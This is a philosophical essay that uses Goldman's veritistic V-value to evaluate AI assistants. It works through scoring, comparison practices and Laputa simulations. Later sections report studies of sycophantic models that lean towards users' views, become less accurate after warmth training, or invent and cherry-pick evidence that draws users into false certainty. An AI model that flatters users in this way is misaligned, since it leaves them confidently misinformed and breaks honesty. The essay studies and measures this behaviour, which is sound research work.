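# Veritistic social epistemology as a yardstick for AI information practices

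## What does it mean to judge a practice by the beliefs it produces?

Veritistic social epistemology is an approach in philosophy that judges social practices by how far they lead people to believe what is true. "Veritistic" comes from *veritas*, the Latin for truth. Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, and its social branch studies what people learn from and through one another. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman sketched the approach in the 1980s and set it out at length in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) lists testimony, argument, science, law, democracy and the Internet among the book's subjects. AI assistants came later, but they now answer many questions that people used to take to a search engine, a reference book or a friend, so it makes sense to examine them in the same way.

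Philosophers since Descartes had mostly studied the lone inquirer. In *Social Epistemology*, a short statement of the book's programme, Goldman (1999) started from the observation that most of what people believe comes, directly or indirectly, from what others say and write. He wanted to evaluate those influences as well as describe them, by asking whether a given practice raises or lowers the level of knowledge among the people who use it or are affected by it, and whether another practice would do better.

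He used "social practice" broadly, to mean any sequence of events that involves two or more agents and helps to produce beliefs. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) gives lying, telling the truth, trusting people and asking a friend as examples. A country's libel law or its rules of evidence would also qualify.

*Social Epistemology* (Goldman 2009), a later paper with the same short title, uses forensic laboratories as a model case. Each jurisdiction is typically served by a single laboratory, whose staff know that prosecutors like reports that match the defendant to the crime scene. The economist Roger Koppl argued that this monopoly leads to false reports. He and his colleagues then ran a gaming experiment that mimicked the situation, and the error rate fell by two-thirds when three senders reported instead of one. The example has what the programme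 needs: two ways of arranging a practice, a question with a true answer, and a count of how often each arrangement leads people to a wrong answer.

### Truth rather than agreement

Goldman judges a practice by whether it leads people to gain or lose confidence in truths. He rejected agreement as the goal, arguing that a consensus that the earth is flat would be no great intellectual achievement, however much peace it kept. If someone's degree of belief in a statement rises from 0.40 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, she has gained if the statement is true and lost if it is false. Goldman's numerical score, the V-value, builds on this measure.

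Goldman made the same argument against the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Habermas's "ideal speech situation", every participant has an equal chance to open a discussion, make assertions and voice wishes, and the aim is agreement by force of the better argument. Goldman replied that giving everyone an equal chance to speak is a poor general rule for finding the truth. It isn't obviously a mistake for newspapers to give their columnists more room than their letter-writers, or for philosophy journals to publish only work that meets professional standards.

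The flat-earth example does not adequately answer Habermas, who never proposed to count just any agreement. A better example is a group of people who argue fairly and on equal terms but share the same misleading evidence. The better argument may then lead them to agree on something false, so their debate would succeed by a consensus standard but fail by Goldman's. However, Habermas was concerned with moral and political discussion, and Goldman allowed that democracy may matter more than knowledge does.

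All this assumes that a statement's truth does not normally depend on whether anyone believes it. Philosophers call this realism about truth. Social constructionists, who had a large following in the humanities when Goldman wrote, denied it. Two of them, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, had watched scientists in a neuroendocrinology laboratory collect traces from their instruments, write them up, argue over the documents with other laboratories and eventually stop arguing. On their account, a statement becomes a fact when scientists no longer contest it. Goldman answered that the arguing explains why the scientists came to agree, but does not rule out an earlier cause, namely whatever produced the traces on the instruments. He accepted that people invent many of their categories, such as Tuesday and manslaughter. But once people have days of the week, it is simply true or false that a man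 gave his talk on Tuesday.

The constructionist view also has odd implications. Goldman recounts that when researchers concluded that the pharaoh Ramses II had probably died of tuberculosis, Latour objected that the bacillus could not have killed him because it was not discovered until the nineteenth century.

The constructionists' evidence is consistent with realism, though that doesn't prove realism. Goldman needs realism to be true. If accepting a statement made it true, any practice that got everyone to accept a statement would make it true, and successful propaganda would score perfectly by his standard.

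### One kind of value among others

Veritism is the view that true belief is the basic good by which to judge beliefs and practices from an intellectual point of view. In Olsson's summary, states such as knowledge, error and ignorance are good or bad in themselves, while a practice has only instrumental value, meaning that it is good insofar as it produces the good states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* illustrates instrumental value with a pile of cash in a mattress, which is worth having only for what it can buy.

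Veritists therefore give a practice no credit for its distinguished history. Milton and Mill defended freedom of speech as the best route to truth, and a veritist treats that claim as a hypothesis about what people would end up believing. Goldman distinguished a version of the idea in which government stays out of the market for speech entirely from one in which it may intervene so that speakers with less money get a hearing. He treated both as practices to be assessed.

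Someone can accept truth as the standard for inquiry "from an intellectual point of view" and leave open how much truth matters in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* reports a comparison the philosopher Ernest Sosa makes with coffee making, where great taste may be the fundamental goal even though nobody supposes that great-tasting coffee is good for its own sake. Goldman himself said that intellectual value need not be the weightiest kind and that other values can probably override it. For example, it would be wrong to build an AI assistant that told strangers what was in a person's medical records, even though it would add to the strangers' true beliefs.

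Ten years later, Goldman went further. Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres had proposed that donors to election campaigns pay into a blind trust, so that candidates would not know whom to reward. Goldman found the idea promising and concluded that social epistemology should be ready to work with goals that rank ignorance above knowledge. He compared the field to engineering, where a small country with aggressive neighbours might want border bridges that carry ordinary traffic but collapse under tanks. He thought the ranking that puts true belief highest could remain central to the field without being essential to it. V-value uses only that ranking, so a high score is never enough by itself to decide what anyone ought to do.

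Philosophers also disagree about whether truth is the only basic good even within the intellectual domain. Pritchard (2021), in *In Defence of Veritism*, observes that epistemologists used to assume it was but no longer do. Some now put knowledge or understanding in truth's place, and others count several basic goods. Jonathan Kvanvig's list, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes making sense of one's experience and inquiring responsibly. Pritchard thinks the critics abandoned veritism too early and for weak reasons.

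### Is true belief enough?

Goldman uses "knowledge" in a weaker sense than most philosophers do when he speaks of raising people's knowledge. Weak knowledge is true belief, whether or not the believer has good grounds for it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steve believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because their pinstriped uniforms look sharp. His belief is true, so he has weak knowledge. Yolanda believes the same thing because she knows the team's statistics. Most people would rather be in Yolanda's position, and would hesitate to say that Steve knows the team is good. The philosopher Elke Brendel objected to Goldman's programme in 2009 because she thought true belief without good grounds was too little.

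Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, defended the weak sense of "know", which means "believe truly", by contrasting knowledge with ignorance. Suppose someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. We would naturally count everyone who has the information, including a person who got it from somebody she knew to be untrustworthy, and call everyone else ignorant of it. For any true statement, then, a person either knows it or is ignorant of it. If knowledge also required good grounds, a person who believed the truth on bad grounds would count as ignorant of it, which is the wrong word for him. Only the weak sense fits the contrast. Goldman and Olsson granted that the word has a stronger sense too.

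This is a decent argument about a word, but it does little against the objection, which concerns what is worth having. Plato offers the veritist a better answer. In the *Meno*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Socrates remarks that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there just as well as knowledge does. Plato answers that knowledge is tied down, so a traveller who knows the way is less likely to lose confidence when the road seems to head in the wrong direction. A veritist can accept this without changing the standard, because the grounds for the belief in this story only keep a true belief in place. Grounds can also help true beliefs spread. Goldman noted that testimony leads to gains in true belief only where hearers can tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones, and a speaker who can give good reasons makes that easier.

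A veritist cannot rate Yolanda above Steve when the difference in their grounds never changes what anybody believes. Dogmatists hold their beliefs at least as firmly as people with good grounds do, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so good grounds do not always provide the extra stability that Plato hoped for. Anyone who still thinks Yolanda is better off disagrees with Goldman in a way that no refinement of the score will resolve.

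### Testing answers and testing beliefs

An AI assistant fits the programme with little adjustment. Goldman (2000), in *Veritistic Social Epistemology*, listed communication technologies and their applications among the things to assess, alongside speakers, editors and publishers. His definition of a practice requires two or more agents. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system is an agent, but the people who wrote the training text, the developers who built the system and the user who reads its reply all are, so the definition is met either way. The assessment covers the whole practice of asking an assistant, which consists of the question, the reply, the user's reading of it, and what the user believes afterwards.

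Much of the usual testing of AI assistants uses answer tests, which score what an assistant says. MedQA for medicine and LegalBench for law are two examples, both among the popular benchmarks named in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026). A belief test instead scores what users believe before and after they use the assistant.

Suppose a woman asks whether she can refreeze raw chicken that has thawed. The assistant correctly replies that she can if it thawed in the refrigerator but should not if it sat on the counter for hours. Hers thawed in the refrigerator. A test of the assistant's answers would score this one as correct. But she might skim the reply, notice only the words "should not" and throw the chicken away. Or she might read all of it and still trust her mother, who always said never to refreeze meat. Either way, she holds a false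 belief despite receiving a correct answer. A test of her beliefs would show no gain, and if she misread the reply, it could well show a loss. The two tests can also differ when the answer is wrong, since a user who knows better won't be misled by it.

Research on fact-checking offers some evidence that the gap exists in practice. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted verification, cites earlier findings that the framing of AI-written summaries shifts users' confidence independently of accuracy, and that a system's verdict can trigger confirmation bias instead of correcting it. The study also observes that evaluators measure assistants' capability and helpfulness with increasing precision but pay far less attention to whether assistants support users' own judgment. A belief test doesn't measure this more demanding aim, since a user may gain a true belief without getting better at checking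 the next claim alone.

Marchal and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, focus on the source of information and ask what makes an AI system deserve trust. Their criteria are competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour. Competence includes distinguishing established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and being able to explain why a debate exists. A falsifiable system gives its evidence and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, so that someone could prove it wrong. Virtuous behaviour covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and willingness to revise, all judged by the system's conduct regardless of its inner states. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds similar demands. For instance, a system should keep signalling its limits when a user questions its output or asks for confirmation,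 and it should not marginalise the knowledge of particular communities.

For a veritist, these qualities are means to true belief, and they can fail to produce it. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that users may ignore a complex explanation, or rely too much on a system merely because it gives one. An assistant with all of these qualities could therefore leave its users worse informed than one that gives no reasons but happens to be right and is believed. The two standards do overlap, since Marchal and colleagues also want long-term studies of users and of public knowledge more widely.

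There are still practical reasons to examine the source. A developer can study an assistant's conduct without recruiting users. And if AI systems come to outperform human knowledge in some field, evaluators may have no independent way to check the systems' answers or users' beliefs about the same questions. Marchal and colleagues suggest that evaluators should then judge whether the systems' reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

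## How is the score calculated?

A belief test scores a person's belief before and after she uses a practice. In Goldman's scoring, if she believes the true answer to a question to degree X, her belief has a V-value of X. Olsson, who sets out the calculation from Goldman's 1999 book, gives the example of Mary, who wonders whether it will rain tomorrow and believes to degree 0.8 that it will. If it rains, her belief has a V-value of 0.8. If it stays dry, the true answer is "no" and her V-value is 0.2, assuming that her confidence in the two answers adds up to 1.

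For simplicity, Goldman mostly discussed yes-or-no questions. He counted a belief only if it answers a question that interests the person who holds it.

Goldman also mentioned a coarser version with three states, in which believing the truth scores 1, suspending judgment scores 0.5 and rejecting the truth scores 0. The finer version keeps this order but also distinguishes degrees of confidence, so believing a truth to degree 0.9 is better than believing it to degree 0.7. In 2009 he added that a very low degree of belief in a truth might have negative value, whereas the scale in his book stops at 0. Moving the zero point would not change a practice's score, which depends only on how far beliefs move.

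### From one person to a group

When one person uses a practice once, its score is the change in her V-value. Most practices affect many people, so Goldman took an average. In his example, four people want to know whether a statement is true, and it is. The table shows each person's degree of belief in the statement before and after using a practice.

| Person | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
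| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 |

The practice scores +0.20, even though the third person ends up less confident of the truth than before. The fourth person, who began close to certain of the wrong answer, accounts for more than half of the gains. Without him, the mean change would be only about +0.07. A respectable average can therefore come mainly from correcting one badly mistaken person, so well-informed people can't infer from it whether the practice is good for them. Whether one person's gain should offset another's loss at all is a separate question.

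The three-state version gives different results for the same four people, depending on how confident someone must be to count as believing. If any degree above 0.5 counts as belief and any degree below it as rejection, the group goes from two believers and two rejecters to four believers. The gain is +0.50, and the third person's loss disappears. If belief requires at least 0.75 and rejection at most 0.25, the gain is +0.25, and her loss appears as a move from belief to suspended judgment. So an evaluator who can get users to report a degree of confidence should probably do so, although "yes", "no" and "not sure" are easier to ask for.

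### From one occasion to a practice

The table covers one application of the practice, to one question and one group. To score the practice itself, Goldman averaged over many applications. An evaluator works out the mean change among the people in each application, then takes the mean of those results, giving each application equal weight regardless of how many people it involved. Olsson suggests that the applications should differ in the number of people involved and in what they believed at the start.

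Goldman wanted the average to reflect a practice's "propensities", meaning how it would tend to perform across a range of possible uses, and not just the "frequencies" in its record. One reason is that chance can strongly affect a record. Suppose that in its first month an AI assistant mostly received questions about a heavily reported election, on which its sources were plentiful and its users could easily catch mistakes. Its results would be a poor guide to how it would do with questions about tenancy law. Goldman also wanted to evaluate untried practices, which have no record. He concluded that establishing a propensity takes theory and background evidence as well as observation, and he thought this made the whole task extremely difficult.

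To simulate the applications, Olsson and Staffan Angere wrote a program called Laputa, which models networks of people who are all trying to answer the same yes-or-no question. At each step, a person may investigate the question, pass on a view to others or listen to theirs. The program then updates everyone's degrees of belief, and their trust in one another, by the rules of probability. It can generate thousands of random networks that follow a given practice and calculate the average rise in belief in the truth.

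In one test, Olsson compared telling the truth with lying. Truth tellers asserted a statement when they believed it to a degree above 0.9, and liars asserted it when their degree of belief was below 0.1. After 100 steps, truth telling had a V-value of 0.292 and lying had 0.098, out of a maximum of 0.5. Surprisingly, lying scored above zero. Olsson explains that listeners gradually identify the liars and start treating what they say as evidence for the opposite.

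That may be part of it, but the simulated people also investigated the question themselves, with an accuracy of around 0.75, so their beliefs would have tended to improve even if nobody had spoken. To find out whether the lying helped, one would have to run the same networks without communication and subtract their gain from 0.098. The difference could be negative, which would mean the lying did harm.

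### An AI assistant with four users

Suppose four people with colds ask an assistant whether antibiotics would cure them. The assistant gives the true answer, which is no, and correctly adds that doctors do prescribe antibiotics for bacterial infections that sometimes follow a cold. The table shows each user's degree of belief in the true answer. The last column shows what it would have been if the user had used an ordinary search engine instead. The numbers are invented.

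| User | Before | After the assistant | After a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Carla | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dev | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The assistant would get full marks on an answer test, but it scores +0.10 on the belief test. Ana and Ben learn something, Carla already knew the answer, and Dev reads only the part about prescriptions and ends up thinking he probably needs some.

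This is one application, and the V-value is an average across applications. Suppose the assistant next answers a question about Sunday buses from an old timetable, and its users' mean degree of belief in the truth falls by 0.20. On a third question, the mean rises by 0.25. The assistant's V-value over the three applications is (0.10 − 0.20 + 0.25) / 3, or +0.05. Three questions are far too few to reveal a tendency, and a different three could easily have reversed the sign.

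### Compared with what?

On the question about antibiotics, the assistant improved the four users' beliefs by 0.10 on average, while the search engine would have improved them by 0.15. The assistant therefore leaves them 0.05 worse informed than if they had used the search engine, but 0.10 better informed than if they had looked nothing up. A score means little until the evaluator names a comparison practice, which is whatever people would do without the practice under study.

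The starting beliefs have the same mean in both columns, 0.60, so the difference between the two gains equals the difference between the final means, 0.70 and 0.75. In a real study, the same person can't learn the same thing for the first time in two ways. The evaluator can assign users at random to one practice or the other, so that the two groups start out alike apart from chance.

The comparison practice can be a different system. For example, the adversarial trials of Britain and America can be compared with the judge-led trials of continental Europe. It can also be the same system with one rule changed. Goldman discussed a 2006 British libel case in which a company sued the European edition of the *Wall Street Journal* for reporting that Saudi Arabia was monitoring certain bank accounts. The law required newspapers to prove what they printed, and nobody could prove in open court what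 a secretive government was doing. Britain's highest court sided with the newspaper because the story was in the public interest. Goldman thought the ruling would improve the public's beliefs on balance, since fear of lawsuits had kept true stories out of print. That is plausible, but the comparison also depends on how many false stories the old rule had kept out, which he did not estimate.

The early debate over Wikipedia shows how much the choice of standard can matter. When Wikipedia was new, its critics usually compared it with traditional encyclopedias. Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, reports that it did fairly well even by that standard. *Nature* had found its science entries only slightly less reliable than those of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In a blind comparison of a few philosophy entries, the philosopher P. D. Magnus found more major errors in Wikipedia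 but many more minor ones in *Britannica*.

Fallis then took up Bertrand Meyer's suggestion that *Britannica* was the wrong comparison, because without Wikipedia most of its readers would have used a search engine and read whatever free websites came up. Earlier studies had found a good deal of inaccurate information on such sites, so Fallis concluded that Wikipedia presumably compared even better with them than with *Britannica*.

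Meyer's comparison is the right one for deciding whether people are better off with Wikipedia, but Fallis's evidence for the result is indirect. He cited no study that tested Wikipedia and the websites people would otherwise have read on the same questions. The studies of website accuracy he cited dealt with health information. He also referred to "randomly chosen websites", but search engines don't choose websites at random. Moreover, all these studies were answer tests, because they checked what the sources said. Fallis did consider readers' beliefs in one respect. He thought people were more likely to overestimate the reliability of a traditional encyclopedia than that of Wikipedia, which warns them that it may be wrong. If so, the same error would do more harm in *Britannica*, because readers would believe it more firmly.

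Scores are also harder to compare when one practice depends on another. Goldman's *The Social Epistemology of Blogging* (2008) discusses a claim by the judge Richard Posner that bloggers, taken together, correct errors better than newspapers do. Posner conceded that bloggers copied their news from newspapers without paying, and might in the long run leave the newspapers unable to fund their reporting. Goldman replied that one therefore can't compare blogs and newspapers as independent alternatives, and that blogs don't deserve all the credit for the errors they correct.

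AI assistants raise the same problem, since they draw on text that other people wrote. One person deciding whether to switch today can compare an assistant with the web as it is now. But if nearly everyone switched and websites lost the readers who had kept them going, the assistant might have worse material to draw on, and so might anyone who still used a search engine. An evaluator interested in that outcome has to compare a whole information system that includes assistants with one that doesn't. Fallis's case raises a similar problem, because many free websites had copied their content from Wikipedia and would have been different without it.

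### Reliability, power, speed and fecundity

Fallis based his case for Wikipedia on reliability and three other standards, which he credited to Goldman: power, speed and fecundity. Thagard (1997) had already used these standards in *Internet Epistemology* to assess what the Internet was doing for scientists, and traced them to books that Goldman published in 1986 and 1992. Thagard's list also includes a fifth standard, efficiency, or how well a practice limits the resources needed to get true answers.

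Thagard defined the reliability of a practice as the proportion of true beliefs among all the beliefs it produces. For an assistant, this would be the proportion of true beliefs among those users form from its replies. Fallis usually called a source reliable if most of its information was accurate. As he recognised, the two measures can differ, because readers can draw false conclusions from an accurate entry that leaves out something important.

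Power is the ability to help people find true answers to the questions that interest them. An assistant that refuses every difficult question could be perfectly reliable but have very little power. Fallis inferred that Wikipedia was powerful partly from its size, which was several times that of *Britannica*. Size is a rough guide, since extra entries add power only if they answer questions people have.

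V-value combines reliability and power in a single number. Suppose 100 undecided users each ask one question and believe whatever they are told. A bold assistant answers every question and gets 80 right. A cautious one answers only 50, gets 48 right and leaves the other users undecided. The cautious assistant is more reliable, at 96% against 80%, but the bold one has the higher V-value. On the three-state scale, each truth learned is worth +0.5 and each error −0.5, so the bold assistant scores (80 − 20) × 0.5 / 100, or +0.30, and the cautious one scores (48 − 2) × 0.5 / 100, or +0.23.

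This result depends on counting one error as cancelling exactly one truth. The bold assistant produces 32 more true beliefs than its rival and 18 more false ones, so the ranking reverses if an error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a truth is good. Many philosophers would be tempted to weight errors that heavily. Fallis notes that epistemologists typically regard falling into error as the worst outcome, although he also cites William James, who thought it irrational to follow a rule that would keep him from certain truths altogether.

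Fecundity concerns how many people a practice helps. Thagard's example is the printing press, which by his figures raised the number of books from 30,000 before Gutenberg to 9 million by 1500. An average over a practice's users alone does not measure fecundity, because it does not depend on how many users there are. The evaluator can include fecundity by averaging over everyone interested in the question. Suppose 10,000 people are interested. If 1,000 of them use an expensive specialist service and gain 0.30 on average, the average for the whole group rises by 0.03. If 5,000 of them use a free assistant and gain only 0.10 on average, it rises by 0.05.

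Speed is how quickly a practice leads to true answers, and its effect on V-value depends on when the evaluator measures beliefs again. A minute after asking, the assistant's user may have the right answer while someone who wrote to a librarian has nothing. A week later, the person who wrote to the librarian may be better informed. Efficiency doesn't affect V-value, so an evaluator would have to report how much money or effort an assistant takes alongside its score.

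These standards often conflict. Fallis points out that giving experts more control over Wikipedia might make it more reliable but also put off other contributors, and that waiting for experts to approve each entry would slow it down. An AI assistant that checked several sources before replying would probably also be more reliable but slower. Fallis thinks the right balance depends on what the information is for. Someone who is just curious can put up with a few errors, while someone choosing a medical treatment has good reason to wait for a more reliable answer. However, a 0.10 rise in true belief increases V-value by the same amount in both cases.

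## Can the score be worked out when the truth is in dispute?

An evaluator can score beliefs about antibiotics and colds because she knows the answer. But people also ask AI assistants whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and on questions like that she may not know which users' beliefs are true. Goldman raised this difficulty himself, and also the difficulty that even an evaluator who knew every answer would have to judge a practice across its possible uses as well as its actual ones.

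Goldman replied that a clear standard is worth having even when it is hard to apply. He argued that a business benefits from writing down the qualifications for a job, however difficult it may be to tell which applicants have them. Olsson thinks the analogy works against Goldman, because if nobody could ever tell whether an applicant met the qualifications, writing them down would have been a waste of time.

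Olsson is right about that extreme case, but most cases are less extreme. An employer who can't observe honesty directly can still check references, and she is more likely to do so if honesty is on her list. An evaluator who adopts V-value likewise has a reason to look for evidence of what an assistant's users end up believing, even if the evidence is patchy. Still, a standard that could never rank two practices would be of little use, so Goldman needs a way to score practices on disputed questions.

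### Scoring without the answer

Olsson's solution is that the evaluator often doesn't need to know the true answer. Suppose a man asks a meteorologist friend whether it will rain tomorrow, and she is right 80% of the time whether the next day turns out wet or dry. Asking her is then equally valuable in either case. Olsson calls such a practice truth-invariant, meaning that it is equally reliable whichever answer is true. He thinks this holds for most practices that epistemologists have discussed, including trusting other people, lying and reasoning.

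However, the 80% figure must come from comparing the friend's forecasts with the weather on earlier days. Truth-invariance therefore means that the evaluator doesn't need to know the answer to this question, but she still needs to know the answers to many similar ones. For an AI assistant, she could measure accuracy on settled questions in economics and assume that it is about the same on disputed ones. That assumption is risky. Questions often stay in dispute because the evidence is thin or conflicting, which probably makes an assistant's answers less reliable too.

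Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, raise a more philosophical worry. Anyone who checks a source against outcomes has to treat her observation of those outcomes as completely reliable, and that confidence itself needs justifying. Still, they accept that distinguishing a source's reports from observed outcomes makes sense in practice. For example, a pregnancy test can be wrong, but by ordinary standards a later birth settles whether the woman was pregnant.

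### When reliability depends on the answer

Some practices are not truth-invariant. Olsson imagines a meteorologist who always predicts rain, and so is right before every wet day and wrong before every dry one. Many medical tests are also better at detecting a disease in people who have it than at ruling it out in people who don't, or the other way round.

For these practices, Olsson proposes taking the expected value. The evaluator works out the V-value on the assumption that a statement p is true, does the same on the assumption that it is false, and weights each result by its probability:

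V = P(p) × V(if p) + P(not-p) × V(if not-p)

The score for an AI assistant that tends to agree with its users depends on how often those users are right. Suppose the assistant affirms a user's suggestion 95% of the time when it is true and rejects it 50% of the time when it is false, and the user adopts the answer with full confidence. If 30% of users' suggestions are true, the expected V-value of their beliefs afterwards is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.635. If 80% are true, it is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.86.

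These figures are much better for the second group, but they describe final beliefs, and a practice's score is the change it makes. Suppose everyone starts out believing their own suggestion to degree 0.80. The first group then begins with an average V-value of 0.38 and the second with 0.68. The assistant adds about 0.26 for the first group and 0.18 for the second, so the users who end up worse informed gain more. An evaluator who looked only at final beliefs would credit the assistant with what the second group already knew.

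The formula also requires a value for P(p). Olsson's examples come from medicine, where good estimates exist. According to the figures he cites, about 0.3% of adults in West and Central Europe had HIV, and about 1% of elderly people have Parkinson's disease. Without such estimates, the evaluator has to use her own degree of belief, so the score depends partly on her opinion. Olsson recognises that this may be unacceptable to Goldman, who considers the value of a practice objective. For a one-off question, such as whether a particular tax cut will raise growth next year, this problem seems unavoidable.

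An evaluator can still sometimes rank two assistants without knowing exactly what proportion of users' suggestions are true. If one assistant is right 75% of the time whether or not the user's suggestion is true, the agreeing assistant does better only when more than about 56% of suggestions are true. Two evaluators who put the proportion at 60% and 90% would disagree about the scores but agree about which assistant to prefer.

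Real assistants show the same pattern in a milder form. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches to three models, sometimes adding that the user believed the answer was yes or no. When the Qwen model reasoned before replying, it answered 71.0% of the questions correctly if the user was right and 56.1% if the user was wrong. When the researchers added an instruction not to accommodate the user's view unless it was factually true, Qwen became almost truth-invariant, with 64.4% and 63.3% correct respectively.

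By Olsson's formula, the instruction raises the expected share of correct answers only if users' stated beliefs are right less than about 52% of the time. Above that point, users' opinions are reliable enough that leaning towards them makes correct answers more likely. So a developer who wants to maximise V-value can't assume that less agreement is better.

The evaluator also has to find out what a model's reliability depends on. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek without reasoning was about as accurate with users who were right (48.1%) as with users who were wrong (47.4%). *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports models that lean towards answering "no", whether or not "no" amounts to agreement. For those models, p should be the statement that the correct answer is "yes". Training can also change the pattern. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes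 them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models to be warm and found that their error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when users expressed false beliefs.

All these tests examine answers, and the agreeing-assistant example assumes that users adopt the answer. But users may sometimes find it hard to tell what the answer is. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models that correct a false statement often obscure the correction by mixing it with affirmation.

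### How Laputa works

Olsson offered Laputa as an answer to Goldman's second difficulty because it can simulate uses that have never occurred. Each simulated person has a starting degree of belief in p, a chance of investigating at each step, a level of accuracy when she does, and a degree of trust in her own investigations. Each link between two people has a chance of carrying a message, a level of confidence the speaker needs before asserting anything, and the listener's degree of trust in the speaker. Trust here is the listener's estimate of how likely the speaker is to be right.

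When a message arrives, the program applies Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence. If a listener believes p to degree b and trusts the speaker to degree t, then hearing "p" changes her degree of belief to

tb / (tb + (1 − t)(1 − b))

For example, an undecided listener who trusts a speaker to degree 0.75 raises her confidence in the speaker's claim from 0.50 to 0.75. If a second, equally trusted speaker says the same, her confidence rises to 0.90.

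Her trust changes too, depending on how well the message fits what she already believes. Suppose she believes p to degree 0.80 and trusts a speaker to degree 0.67, and he says p is false. Her belief in p falls to 0.67. Her trust in him falls to 0.58 if her initial uncertainty about his reliability has the form that von Sydow and colleagues use.

When trust is below 0.50, a message counts as evidence for the opposite. In one of Olsson's examples, a simulated Sherlock Holmes trusts his brother Mycroft to degree 0.19. When Mycroft denies p, Holmes's belief in p rises from 0.52 to 0.82. Olsson uses this effect to explain why lying scored above zero. He adds that it works best for yes-or-no questions. If a known liar says "no", the listener can infer that the answer is yes, but if he says that the train leaves at 9:15, the listener can rule out only that time.

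Laputa treats p as true throughout, which makes no difference for a truth-invariant practice. For an assistant that agrees with its users, the evaluator would have to simulate both the case where p is true and the case where p is false, then combine the results with the formula.

Laputa does the arithmetic, but Goldman's difficulty was mainly in knowing how a practice would perform in circumstances nobody has observed, and Laputa's user has to supply those circumstances. In his test of lying, Olsson chose, rather than measured, how accurate people's investigations would be. Laputa is better suited to finding out which settings matter. For example, when Olsson made people's own investigations no more accurate than a coin toss, the V-value was zero, however much they talked to one another.

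Later studies have used Laputa in this way. In *Norms of assertion and communication in social networks*, Olsson and Vallinder (2013) asked how sure people should be before they assert something. Requiring certainty was best when inquiry and communication could go on indefinitely, but a lower threshold was better in less ideal conditions. Angere and Olsson found that adding links to a network can make the group perform worse, partly because low-quality information then spreads more easily. In *Answers to 5 Questions in Social Epistemology*, Olsson (2015) described a preliminary study of juries in which adding jurors beyond 15 helped little. He called the results rudimentary.

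### Can listeners learn whom to distrust?

Von Sydow and colleagues tested Laputa's rule for updating trust in harsher conditions than Olsson's. When the evidence people got from the world was right only 33% of the time, their beliefs moved away from the truth on average, even though the rule allows for sources that are usually wrong. Olsson's listeners could check the liars against their own investigations, which were mostly right and which they trusted.

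Updating trust can do harm even when the evidence is fairly good. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, people who communicated and updated their trust learned quickly at first. But some networks then split into lasting camps, probably because people began to treat what the other side said as evidence for their own view. In the long run, people whose trust never changed did better on average.

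Users often have little to check an AI assistant's answers against, because they ask about things they don't know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people learned to rely less on a consistently wrong assistant only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation.

Flattery is also harder to deal with than lying. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who discusses a yes-or-no question with a chatbot and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports her opinion,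 inventing evidence if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

When every reply was sycophantic and users suspected nothing, the chatbot drew half of them towards a false belief and the other half, in the same way, towards the truth. Users' average belief in the truth would have stayed at about 0.50, where it began, so the chatbot's V-value would have been roughly zero even though it had badly misled half its users.

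The researchers then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and who estimated how often it was during the conversation. These users became certain of false claims much less often. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Heavier sycophancy was easier to detect. Limiting the chatbot to true statements did not remove the danger. Carefully selected true statements misled these wary users more than made-up ones did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

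These results suggest that the score for lying is a poor guide to how a flattering assistant would score. A listener who has found out a liar can learn from what he says by reversing it, because it depends on what he believes. But what a flatterer says depends on what the listener believes, so she learns nothing about the question by reversing it and can at best ignore it.

### One source for millions of people

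Laputa treats every speaker as a separate witness, which is unrealistic when millions of people use the same assistant. The listener who became 90% sure of p had heard it from two friends, each of whom she trusted to degree 0.75. If both were repeating the same reply from the same assistant, she had heard from one witness and should have been only 75% sure. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that real networks usually violate this assumption of independence.

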